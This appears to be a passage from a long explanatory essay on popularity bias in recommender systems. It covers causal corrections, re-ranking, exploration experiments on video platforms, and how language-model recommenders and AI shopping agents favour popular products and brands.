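An item may be popular because the service kept showing it, because it is good, or because people like to choose what others choose. Causal adjustment tries to remove some of these effects and keep the rest. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, remove the effect of popularity on what the service shows, and keep its effect on what people choose. They train a model that scores item $i$ for user $u$ as

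$$\text{score}_{ui} = \text{match}_{ui} \times m_i^{\gamma},$$

where $m_i$ is the item's recent share of all interactions and $\gamma$ sets how strongly popularity raises clicks. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and a hit film has 100 times the share of a niche film. The popularity factor is then $100^{0.1} = 1.58$ times as large for the hit. If the model needs to score the hit 1.5 times as high to fit a user's clicks, popularity accounts for the whole lead, and the niche film comes out as a slightly better match.

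Zhang and colleagues then recommend items either by match alone, dropping the popularity factor, or by match multiplied by a forecast of the item's popularity in the next period, since people do choose what is in fashion. They tested both methods on the last of ten time periods, with popularity left as it was. The figures are again the share of hidden choices in the top 20.

| Method | Kwai (short videos) | Douban (films) | Tencent (short videos) |
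|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.54% | 2.74% | 5.53% |
| Popularity removed | 1.43% | 4.53% | 7.15% |
| Forecast popularity added | 2.88% | 5.65% | 13.98% |

Removing popularity improved accuracy, even on a test that contained the usual popular items, and stopped the model from adding to the concentration in the log. Zhang and colleagues sorted items by popularity into ten groups with equal total interactions. Ordinary matrix factorization recommended the most popular group most often, and the rate fell almost steadily with popularity. With popularity removed, the rates were much closer to equal, though the least popular group still got too few recommendations.

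The further gain from the forecast is harder to interpret, because a forecast of which videos will be popular also predicts which videos the platform will show. Researchers cannot tell from logged clicks whether users are following fashion or the platform is promoting the same videos again, which is the effect the method was designed to remove.

Researchers also disagree about conformity, the tendency to follow the crowd. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) treats popularity that comes from quality as benign and popularity that comes from conformity as harmful, and keeps only the first. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) found that eliminating popularity altogether cut performance by 41%. Someone who watches a series because her colleagues talk about it does want to watch it, so removing conformity can mean ignoring a real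 preference. Conformity is also hard to isolate. Assuming that quality stays constant while conformity follows recent trends doesn't fully separate them, because a good series may also be in fashion. The Music Lab experiment could measure the two separately because some of its listeners never saw what others chose, but an ordinary log contains no such group.

### Penalties, and the correction at Zalando

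Regularization adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

Zhu and colleagues' method, Zerosum, adds a penalty that grows with the gap between a user's scores for items she likes equally. If the jazz fan in the earlier example likes the pop hit and the obscure record equally, the penalty pushes their scores of 6 and 4.5 closer together. Lin and colleagues penalise the strongest pattern in the table of scores, which is the one that follows popularity. In both methods, a larger penalty weight $\lambda$ reduces popularity bias but usually increases prediction error.

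Zalando's correction for position bias shows how quickly the downsides of correction can grow. Dzhoha and colleagues gave the model the slot number as an input and avoided propensity weights, which are hard to estimate and have high variance. They also added a penalty on large slot effects. With a weaker penalty, the model can attribute more clicks to position and fewer to the item. They tried three penalty strengths on logged data before the live trial.

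| Penalty on slot effects | Popularity of the top six items | Relevant items found in the top six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −4.3% | −0.15% |
| 0.0001 | −8.7% | −0.97% |
| 0.00001 | −14.7% | −1.64% |

The first reduction in popularity barely lowered accuracy, but doubling the reduction lowered it about six times as much. Dzhoha and colleagues used the mildest version in the live trial described earlier, where it spread visibility more evenly with no significant loss. Average popularity fell by 2.9% for the first 84 items and by about twice that for the first six. Zalando then released the new model. The stronger corrections never reached a live trial, so nobody knows whether customers would have accepted them.

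### Reordering the finished list

A service can also leave the model alone and rearrange its output. *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* (2019) adapts xQuAD, a method that search engines use to cover several meanings of an ambiguous query. The reordering fills the list one slot at a time. A simplified version picks the item with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\, r_{ui} + \lambda\, h_{ud}\,(1 - s_d),$$

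where $r_{ui}$ is the predicted relevance, $d$ is the item's group (head or tail), $h_{ud}$ is that group's share of the user's history, and $s_d$ is its share of the list so far. *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (2019) defines the head as the items that account for 80% of ratings, and the tail as the rest.

Suppose 60% of Maria's history comes from the head and 40% from the tail. Her candidates are three hits with relevance 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and a niche song with relevance 0.70. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the 0.90 hit takes the first slot. The list now includes a head song, so the next hit gets no bonus and scores 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. The niche song scores 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 and takes the second slot, and the 0.85 hit takes the third. The total relevance of Maria's three songs falls from 2.55 to 2.45, about 4%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, her list would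 not change. A listener who prefers hits, with only 5% of their history from the tail, would get the three hits at either setting.

Reordering works with any model, but it depends on that model's relevance scores, which are least reliable for unpopular items. Zhang and colleagues tried xQuAD on their three datasets and found that it barely changed accuracy. They argue that such rules can raise the share of unpopular items but cannot guarantee that users want the promoted ones.

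### Do corrections last?

Most tests measure a correction once, but services retrain their models repeatedly. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) simulated 50 rounds of retraining with eight algorithms on four public datasets. In each round, every simulated user picked one item from a list of 30, and the pick was logged. The researchers applied either xQuAD or calibration, which matches the mix of popular and unpopular items on a user's list to the mix in that user's history.

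Without correction, recommendations became more concentrated over the rounds for nearly every algorithm. On a million MovieLens ratings, both corrections kept the average popularity of recommended items lower throughout. They made a notable difference only at weights of 0.6 or 0.8 out of 1, which left relevance with less than half the weight in the ranking. On Epinions, a product-review site where each user has rated few items, even those weights sometimes had little effect.

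The simulation applied the corrections in every round, so it does not show whether a service could switch them off later. It also makes a lasting correction easier to achieve than it would be in reality. Simulated users chose at random among the 30 items on the list, so a niche item added by the correction was as likely to be picked as a hit. Real users can ignore a poor match. The log would then contain fewer picks of the promoted items, and the correction would have to counteract the model again in the next round.

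### When a measured loss is not a real one

Tests on logged data favour popular items, so they can overstate how much a correction worsens recommendations. Suppose a service replaces four hits on a user's list with four obscure films, and she has a 30% chance of enjoying each of the eight. There is a 50% chance that she has already come across each hit, but only a 1% chance for each obscure film. On average, the choices held out for the test would include 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 of the hits but only 0.012 of the obscure films. By this measure, those four slots lose 98% of their value, although she would enjoy 1.2 of the four films on average in either case. The swap may even help her if she would have found the hits by herself.

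Gupta and colleagues simulated exposure and preferences on a real citation network, so they knew which papers researchers would have cited if they had seen them. Measured against those citations, their corrected models did better than an uncorrected one. On the real data, which records only actual citations, the corrected models performed about as well as the uncorrected one but recommended papers from more fields.

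Tests can also overrate a correction. A balanced test gives it credit for recommending unpopular items that few users may want. DICE, a method that learns users' interests separately from their tendency to conform, did well in such tests when it was introduced. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on later data with the usual popular items, its top 20 recommendations were no better than those of ordinary matrix factorization, and slightly worse on the Tencent dataset. A live trial like Zalando's avoids both problems, at least for effects that show up within a few weeks.

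### Does wider coverage help users?

A correction that does not reduce accuracy may still do little for users, because coverage rises whether or not anyone wants the newly recommended items. In the earlier trial on a short-video platform, viewers watched slightly more when the platform hid half of the small creators' videos.

Schirmer and colleagues found that steering all users away from popular items usually made recommendations match users' own histories less well. Dividing scores by a measure of popularity, much like the discount in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, had the same effect. So they adjusted each user separately. They fed the model made-up histories, some containing only popular items and others only obscure ones, and used the difference between its average internal states for the two kinds of history as a "popularity direction". A small second model estimated how much more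 or less popular each user's recommendations were than the items she usually chose. They then shifted her representation by a matching amount, toward or away from popular items as needed.

This improved the match by between 4% and 16% on four datasets, at settings that reduced accuracy by no more than 10%. However, the average popularity of the recommended items hardly changed, and on one dataset it rose by 4%. Some users got a larger share of obscure items, while others got a larger share of popular ones. A service that only wants to suit its users may therefore have no reason to give unpopular items more exposure overall, and suppliers who want that exposure would need to argue for it on other grounds.

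Existing data often cannot show which obscure items would suit the users who want them. B has only four clicks from 20 showings, so its true appeal could easily be 10% or 30%, and reweighting the data would not narrow that range. The service would have to show B to more people to find out.

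## What happens when a platform deliberately shows unknown items?

Reweighting old data cannot show how appealing an unseen item is. If the service never showed song C, its clicks and propensity are both zero, and the data fit an appeal of 1% as well as an appeal of 40%. A model can predict C's appeal from its genre or language, but it will make the same prediction for every song with the same description, good or bad. To learn more, the service has to play C to some listeners. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, the usual practice of showing whatever currently scores highest.

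### How a bandit algorithm chooses

Bandit algorithms decide when to explore. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines has to divide her coins between the one that has paid best so far and those she has barely tried. One common solution, the upper confidence bound, ranks items by

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated value} + \alpha \times \text{uncertainty}.$$

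An item can therefore rank high because it seems good or because the service knows little about it. A larger $\alpha$ means more exploration.

In the earlier example of thin data, the cautious formula gave estimated click rates of 14.9% for the well-tested item A and 12.9% for the barely tested item B. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.8 percentage points for A and 4.2 for B. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 15.7% and B scores 17.1%, so B gets the next slot. If B's true rate is 20%, the extra showings will typically lift its estimate above A's, and it will keep the slot because of that higher estimate. If its true rate is 10%, its score will typically drop below A's after about 23 showings.

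Thompson sampling, another common method, draws a random value for each item from the range that the data make plausible, rather than adding a bonus. It then shows the item with the highest draw. B would have the highest draw about three times in ten.

On a real service, uncertainty also depends on who is watching. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, describe a YouTube system based on the formula

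$$\text{UCB}_a = \mathbf{x}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\theta}_a + \alpha\sqrt{\mathbf{x}^{\top}\mathbf{A}_a^{-1}\mathbf{x}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of numbers describing the user and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_a$ holds the estimated appeal of video $a$ to different kinds of user. The matrix $\mathbf{A}_a$ grows each time a similar user sees the video, which shrinks the square root. A video can be well tested among teenagers and still uncertain for pensioners. New videos without any showings start with infinite uncertainty, so they go first.

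### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

Suppose a service tries exploration on half its users. They watch several weak new videos and find an excellent one. The next model, trained on their clicks, recommends the excellent video to everyone, including the control group. Only the test group watched the weak videos, but both groups benefit from the discovery, so the comparison can show a loss even if exploration helps the service as a whole.

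To avoid this, researchers at Google split the videos as well as the users. For example, a random 5% of users sees only a random 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users sees only a different 5%. The service explores in one arm, and users in the other cannot see the videos discovered there. All of a creator's videos go into the same arm. The share of videos has to match the share of users, because 5% of users could not give a whole catalogue enough showings to make a difference.

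### Google's early trials

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, used this design for a three-month study on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. The control arm used the normal recommender, and the other arm added slots reserved for new videos and videos with few positive responses. Once a video had collected a set number of positive responses, it "graduated" and competed without help. Su and colleagues counted only what happened after a video graduated.

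| Positive responses after graduation | Time allowed | Change in number of videos reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration therefore gave more new videos a chance to become hits, and it found future hits as well as modest successes. But it did not make success more equal. Among videos with at least 10,000 positive responses, audience sizes looked similarly spread in both arms. Total viewing time almost certainly did not grow by half, so the extra successes must have taken much of their audience from other videos.

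Su and colleagues then tried to show that viewers benefit from a larger pool of successful videos. For four weeks, they hid a different random selection of videos from each user in a test group. The number of satisfied users per day fell, and it fell further the more videos they hid. They infer that adding videos would have the opposite effect, though they warn that the benefit might level off. A bigger problem with the inference is that random hiding removes some hits that a user would have loved, whereas exploration adds newcomers. When the Asian platform in Hu and colleagues' trial hid only small creators' videos, viewers watched slightly more.

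A reserved slot does reduce viewing in the short term. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) reserved one slot for new or little-watched videos for a month, again splitting users and videos together. Total viewing time fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%. About 7% more videos received at least 1,000 showings a day. Creators in the arm with the slot also uploaded more than those in the other arm, and the gap widened during the month, but the paper doesn't report its size. This supports the idea that exposure encourages production, the part of the supplier-exit argument for which Facebook's trial found only a weak effect.

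Showing unknown items reduces engagement more for some viewers than for others. Google's team compared two models for filling the slot, one that relied on a video's description and one that updated every few hours from viewers' reactions. The two drew similar click rates among occasional visitors, but the description-based model did much worse among regular visitors. The team then used the frequently updated model for 40% of regular visitors and the description-based model for everyone else. Compared with using the frequently updated model for a random 20% of all users, this raised time spent on new videos by 8.2%, with no significant change in the number of videos that got 1,000 showings.

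The YouTube bandit system limited the losses from exploration by testing new videos on at most 2% of traffic and showing the best of them to the rest. In the larger version, satisfied engagement fell by 0.19% among users in the test group and rose by 0.15% among everyone else, for a net gain of about 0.14%. Engagement with new videos rose by 8.3%. YouTube frequently changed which users were in the test group, so the loss did not always fall on the same people. In a separate trial that explored a much larger pool of new videos with more traffic, Yi and colleagues measured an engagement loss of only 0.05%.

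A slow system keeps showing a bad video until it receives viewers' reactions. When the YouTube team delayed the feedback by an extra 40 minutes, the click rate on explored videos fell by 4.4%, and a combined measure of engagement and satisfaction with them fell by 23%.

### Choosing the first viewers

Later trials chose more carefully who sees a new item first. An ordinary recommender looks for the best videos for each user. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, reversed the search on Kwai, a short-video platform run by the Chinese company Kuaishou, where creators upload more than four million videos a day. For each new video, their system picks 200 users who are likely to respond to it. It gives more weight to likes and comments than to viewing time, because creators can see likes and comments.

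Simply assigning each video to the users who matched it best did not work. Only 49% of the chosen users opened the app the next day, and some users were the best match for more than 10,000 videos. The team added a model that predicts who will visit, which raised that share to 82%, and limited each user to ten assigned videos. The system uses 2% of all showings.

Chen and colleagues split users and creators together into test groups and compared the system with one that already favoured new videos. The first version raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 showings by 11.7%, and each of four upgrades added between 0.6% and 4.9% over the previous version. The system shows each new video to only 200 viewers, so a video reaches 1,000 showings only if the ordinary recommender also shows it. In a 21-day trial of the final version, the number of creators uploading each day rose gradually to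 2.9% above the control group's, and viewers' activity did not fall.

Two other companies report gains from better matching. At Meta, *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) showed new videos first to people connected to the creator, then to people similar to those who had responded. New videos got 36% more distribution, and viewers engaged with them at the same rate as before. *Prompt Tuning for Item Cold-start Recommendation* (2024) describes a 14-day test on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 30 million users in each group. A new model for matching videos without a history raised the click rate on them by 3.2% and their playing time by 4.8%. All of these results come from the companies' own engineers, who presumably publish successes more often than failures.

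Diversifying recommendations is different from showing unknown items, because a video can be new to a user and popular with everyone else. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports a live experiment that adjusted the mix of recommendations to whether users were likely to want something new or familiar. Overall enjoyment rose by 0.09% and the number of daily users by 0.05%. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a large randomised experiment, an algorithm showed people less novel content than their peers shared with them, but people engaged more with the novel content it did show. "Novel" in that study means varied and not repetitive, so neither experiment provides much evidence about unpopular suppliers.

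### Does the order of showing matter?

Exploration can be unfair to creators even if each is shown the same number of times. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated platform on which all users agree about quality and follow a recommended creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. A good creator therefore gains no followers among users who have already seen a better one, and when recommendations are random, luck determines how many such users the creator is shown to.

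Jaoua and colleagues remove the luck by showing every possible pair of creators in both orders. With three creators, ranked 1 (best) to 3, there are six ordered pairs, so six users are enough. In the first round, each creator appears to two users and gains two followers. In the second round, creator 1 gains the two users who see her after creator 2 or 3, and creator 2 gains the one who sees her after creator 3. The creators end with 4, 3 and 2 followers, in the correct order. In general, with $n$ creators and $k$ users per ordered pair, creator $i$ has $k(2n-i-1)$ followers after two rounds. The platform can then switch to any other recommender.

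An outcome counts as fair to the third-best creator, for example, if she ends up at least third in followers. In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 users, the method was fair to each creator in at least 80% of runs. With random or popularity-based recommendations alone, the figure was as low as 57% or 58% for some creators. Users found good creators just as well as before.

The advantage disappears once a platform has some history. Jaoua and colleagues loaded part of the MovieLens ratings for 100 film noirs before starting, and with about 5% of the ratings loaded, the method did no better than the alternatives. Users who have already found a better film will not go back, so early mistakes become permanent. Nobody has tried the method on a live platform. The assumption that everyone agrees about quality also leaves out niche tastes, which are the main reason for having a long tail.

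### The celebrity sleep reminders

A platform can also explore by accident. In April and May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The boost therefore affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

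*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, June 2026) reports the results. During the campaign week, overall use of the app was 2.18% higher in the boosted group, and use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for the next six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. After the boost ended, games and anime still had a larger share of people's feeds than before, while books and cars had a smaller one.

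Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. They argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data on how much those users liked it. The reminders produced that data, and the system adjusted. The celebrities had a median of 1.12 million followers, so the experiment tested popular content that the system had shown too rarely to particular people. It offers no evidence about how unknown creators would fare.

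It is also unclear whether the changed recommendations caused the extra use. Only about 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group, so the effect on the people the boost reached must have been very large. Luo and colleagues estimate that it raised their overall use by 13.5% and their late-night use by 93%. Yet by my reckoning from their figures, in the eight weeks after the campaign these people got only about one more celebrity video every three or four days, and about four more games videos a day. The extra games videos could result from staying up later, if people watch more of them at night. And since the campaign was meant to help people sleep, the extra use does not show that they were better off.

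### How much exposure is enough?

The first few hundred showings of an item are the most informative. For an item with a true click rate of 15%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 3.6 percentage points after 100 showings, 1.8 after 400 and 0.9 after 1,600. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many showings. A service can therefore reject a poor item after relatively few showings, but would need about 5,000 to reliably distinguish a click rate of 15% from one of 14%.

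Choosing the right viewers helps a niche item more than extra showings do. If 1% of listeners would love a song, 200 random showings produce two positive responses on average and none 13% of the time. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter on a Google short-video service that reduces showings to unsuitable viewers. It withholds a new video from a viewer if their predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average satisfaction rate. For a video that satisfies 30% of viewers, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the cut-off is 22%. The filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, yet 10% more videos became available for general recommendation, and viewers were more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

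The amount of exposure also affects how hard creators try. In Nguyen's model, each newcomer gets a guaranteed number of showings and graduates if enough viewers respond. The threshold motivates creators most when extra effort noticeably changes their chance of graduating. Suppose a creator gets 100 showings and can raise her response rate from 15% to 17% by working harder. If she needs 15 responses, the extra work raises her chance of graduating from about 54% to 74%. If she needs 30, her chance stays close to zero either way, so she has little reason to work harder.

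Past a certain point, more exposure means showing a creator's work to people who do not want it, so money may be a better reward. In the model from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, the best policy rewards less able creators with exposure alone. For creators above a certain level of ability, the platform holds exposure fixed and adds payments.

Guaranteed exposure also invites abuse. If every upload gets 200 viewers, someone who posts 1,000 near-identical clips gets 200,000 views without making anything good. *After One-Click Video* (2026) argues that the effort of making a video used to provide a first screening at no cost to platforms, and that AI generation has removed that effort. In the paper's one-year simulation of a free video platform, the platform stays stable with production at its past level. With 100 times as much production, users and advertising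 revenue decline while costs rise. The simulation's rules for how users and creators leave are illustrative, so the results are not a forecast.

Guaranteeing every new video an audience becomes unworkable if uploads grow much faster than showings. Finding 200 viewers for each of Kwai's four million daily uploads takes up to 800 million showings a day. With 100 times as many uploads and the same number of showings, each video would get two viewers, too few to learn anything. A platform could limit the guarantee to a few videos per account, but uploaders can open more accounts. It could also screen videos before anyone sees them, but it would have to judge them by their descriptions and content alone, and platforms show unknown items because such judgments are unreliable.

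## Do newer AI models and shopping assistants favour popular items too?

Large language models, the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from enormous collections of documents. This has made it easier to judge an item by its description, so a new product can be matched to a shopper's request before anyone has bought it. But those documents cover famous items far more than obscure ones, so a language model can favour popular items even without click data.

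### Fame in text

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for waterproof walking boots in a wide fit. If the model's training data included thousands of pages that mention one big brand and only ten that mention a small one, the model is more likely to name the big brand. Many assistants also look products up. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes the design behind Amazon's Rufus, ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's AI Mode, which searches 50 billion product listings. Software first retrieves some products, and a language model then writes recommendations from them, so a small brand can lose out at either stage.

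The items people write about most are not necessarily the ones that sell best. A best-selling phone cable may attract little comment, while a famous novel may have more essays about it than recent buyers.

Lichtenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, expected popular content to appear more often in language models' training data. They also saw an opportunity in telling a model, in plain words, to recommend less popular items, and they tested such instructions and examined the trade-off with accuracy. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier research found less popularity bias in language-model recommenders than in traditional ones, and that careful instructions reduced it further. However, *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), a benchmark, still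 found popularity bias in the models' errors.

Item descriptions should help most with long-tail and new items, where models trained on clicks do worst. *From Head to Tail* (2026) tested SASRec, a transformer that predicts a person's next choice from earlier ones. SASRec performed 92% to 95% worse on long-tail items than on popular ones, and it never recommended items with no history. A language model can use a new boot's description to match it with similar boots a customer has already bought. One common method is to ask the model which of two new items a customer would prefer, then add its answers to the recommender's training data as if they were real choices.

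Conversational recommenders learn about users by talking to them. *HyCoRec* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Matthew Effect* (2026), by a similar team, link the items, topics and words from a user's conversations to infer wider interests. Both papers assume that the Matthew effect grows as people keep using such a system.

### Language models inside the feedback loop

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, simulated what happens when a service retrains repeatedly on choices that a language model has influenced. They used film ratings from MovieLens, book purchases from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp, and tested three designs:

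- In the first, GPT-4o wrote a profile of each user, which an ordinary recommender then used.
- In the second, GPT-4o added invented choices of new items to the log.
- In the third, a small language model from 2022 produced the recommendations itself.

In each of the simulation's five rounds, users consumed as many items as they really had in that period, but the recommender chose the items. Park and colleagues measured the "popularity gap", which is the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items users really chose.

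The first two designs recommended items that were more popular than users' own choices on all three datasets, even though the second is meant to help new items. The third recommended items that were about as popular as users' choices or slightly less popular. But between 4% and 13% of the items it recommended did not exist, and Park and colleagues suspect that these made-up items made its lists look more diverse.

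The popularity gap kept growing over the five rounds, perhaps partly because the profiles listed the same few favourite genres for many users. The profiles were also often wrong. On MovieLens, they gave the wrong occupation 93% of the time, and GPT-4o described many users as film critics, which is not an occupation in the dataset.

The simulation does not show how much of the bias came from the language model. It measured bias against users' real choices, but ordinary recommenders also recommend popular items more often than users choose them, and drift further towards those items when retrained. In the main test, users accepted every recommendation, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test. The bias was generally weaker when half of the consumption came from users' real choices. In this setting, the share of real choices that the third design found on MovieLens rose by 24% over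 the five rounds, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% when users accepted everything.

By contrast, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation* that later rounds of feedback between two AI models produced a larger share of less popular music artists than the first round. In this test on Last.fm data, one copy of GPT-4o-mini recommended an artist and another played the listener, accepting or rejecting the suggestion with a reason, for up to four rounds.

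The two results are compatible, because Cai and colleagues' loop is a conversation about a single recommendation. No model is retrained, and one listener's choice never affects another's list. The recommender also had few popular artists to choose from. Its options were the artist the listener really played next and 19 random artists, only about four of whom would be among the most popular fifth. The Last.fm test was small too, with about 122 listeners.

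### Diffusion recommenders

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, can also make recommendations. As in collaborative filtering, each item is a list of numbers. In training, the software blends an item's numbers $\mathbf{x}_0$ with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$,

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \sqrt{\lambda_t}\,\mathbf{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\lambda_t}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where $\lambda_t$ shrinks towards zero over many steps $t$, and the model learns to predict the noise. To recommend something, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's history. The result is a list of numbers for an ideal next item, and the service recommends the real items closest to it.

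Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FairDiff*, argue that popularity bias enters this process at two stages. The first is training, where popular items supply most of the examples, so the model learns mostly to reconstruct them. Other models trained on clicks have the same problem.

The second stage is specific to diffusion. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 at the last step, the noisy version of an item still contains its original numbers at a tenth of their size, since $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. But the model starts each recommendation from pure noise, unlike its training inputs. Wu and colleagues argue that the first steps then drift towards the average of the data, where popular items dominate.

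In tests on a diffusion model called CDiff4Rec, a fix for each stage increased the share of long-tail items in the model's lists. Weakening the influence of popularity while the model removes noise raised that share from 9.3% to 13.4%. Correcting the starting noise raised it to 12.7%, and both fixes together raised it to 15.5%. Accuracy rose in every case. These results support the idea of two separate causes, though a fix can work for reasons other than the proposed one.

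Wu and colleagues also found that, as training went on, accuracy rose on popular items and fell on unpopular ones for all the models they compared. The gap was widest for diffusion models. They call this a self-reinforcing Matthew effect, but it is not a feedback loop in the sense used earlier, because the log stayed the same and no user saw a recommendation. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that models rely more on popularity when training stops early. The two findings could both be right, because Lin and colleagues measured how often models recommended popular items, while Wu and colleagues measured accuracy.

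The claim that diffusion models do worse on unpopular items holds for only some of Wu and colleagues' own data. The table shows how often the top 20 recommendations included the item a user chose next. CSRec is one of the stronger conventional models.

| Dataset | Model | Least popular 20% of items | Most popular 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon toys | SASRec | 2.85% | 9.42% |
| | CSRec | 5.32% | 12.94% |
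| | CDiff4Rec (diffusion) | 2.87% | 18.08% |
| Amazon beauty products | SASRec | 1.05% | 12.58% |
| | CSRec | 1.65% | 14.52% |
| | CDiff4Rec (diffusion) | 2.21% | 17.08% |
| Steam (video games) | SASRec | 0.32% | 15.28% |
| | CSRec | 0.55% | 17.23% |
| | CDiff4Rec (diffusion) | 0.85% | 18.95% |

On the toys dataset, the diffusion model found about half as many of the unpopular items people chose as CSRec did. On the other two datasets it did better than CSRec on both popular and unpopular items. Every model did badly on unpopular items, and that matters more to a little-known toy-maker than which of these models a shop uses.

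### Assistants that choose the product

A recommender gives a shopper a list, but a shopping agent can pick one product and buy it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) gives the examples of Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can fill a cart and make routine purchases, and Meta's Muse, which can buy things once the customer approves.

Letting AI assistants shop for people can concentrate sales even if the assistants' judgment is good. An assistant that slightly favours one of two similar kettles may buy it for everyone, even if people choosing for themselves would have split almost evenly. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) gives reasons to expect such uniformity. Language models tend to reproduce average patterns in their training text, and the leading models learn from overlapping text with similar methods.

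Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had several AI models shop in a mock online store that displayed eight products at a time. They randomly varied features of the page, such as product positions and badges. The models often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. Updating a model could also change market shares drastically, even though the products stayed the same.

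The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row follows from the paper's estimates of how strongly each model responds to the number of reviews.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
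| Ten times as many reviews | 22% | 38% | 26% |

Reviews allow past sales to influence future ones. In the paper's model, a product's chance of selection is proportional to its other attractions multiplied by $R^{\gamma}$, where $R$ is its number of reviews and $\gamma$ is 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suppose that everyone shops through the same agent, that reviews build up in proportion to sales, and that one kettle would outsell another by two to one if they had equal numbers of reviews. The better kettle collects more reviews, which widens its lead, until the sales ratio settles at

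$$2^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

That is about 3.3 to 1 with Claude Sonnet 4, 4 to 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 to 1 with GPT-4.1. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, the lead stops growing and the weaker kettle keeps some sales. Early luck also fades in the long run, unlike in the two-product urn model. This calculation assumes the estimates hold for gaps in reviews that may be much larger than those in the experiment.

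A product's position on the page also affects how often AI agents choose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. If a shop puts its bestsellers at the top, agents will therefore tend to increase those products' lead.

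### What small sellers could gain or lose

Later studies examined brand names, which matter most to little-known sellers. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that when products looked identical, language models chose the well-known brand every time. The simulated shoppers in Bougie and colleagues' experiment also gave a product fewer likes when an invented brand name replaced its familiar one. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) calls this "brand familiarity bias" and distinguishes it from a preference for brands with a high market share. It warns that such biases could create oligopolies, markets that a few firms dominate.

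Real products rarely look identical, however, and the agents in the mock shop responded strongly to price and ratings, so an unknown brand with a slightly better rating could still win sales. Small sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a language model do this for one product at a time, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. The gains might shrink if every seller rewrote its descriptions.

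The worst outcome for a small seller is to be missing from an AI model's answer. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a customer may then never consider the brand, even if it fits her needs. The same question can produce different brands when repeated, so the paper asks it many times to estimate each brand's probability of appearing. The paper leaves open whether these probabilities follow popularity or something else, such as how a brand positions itself.

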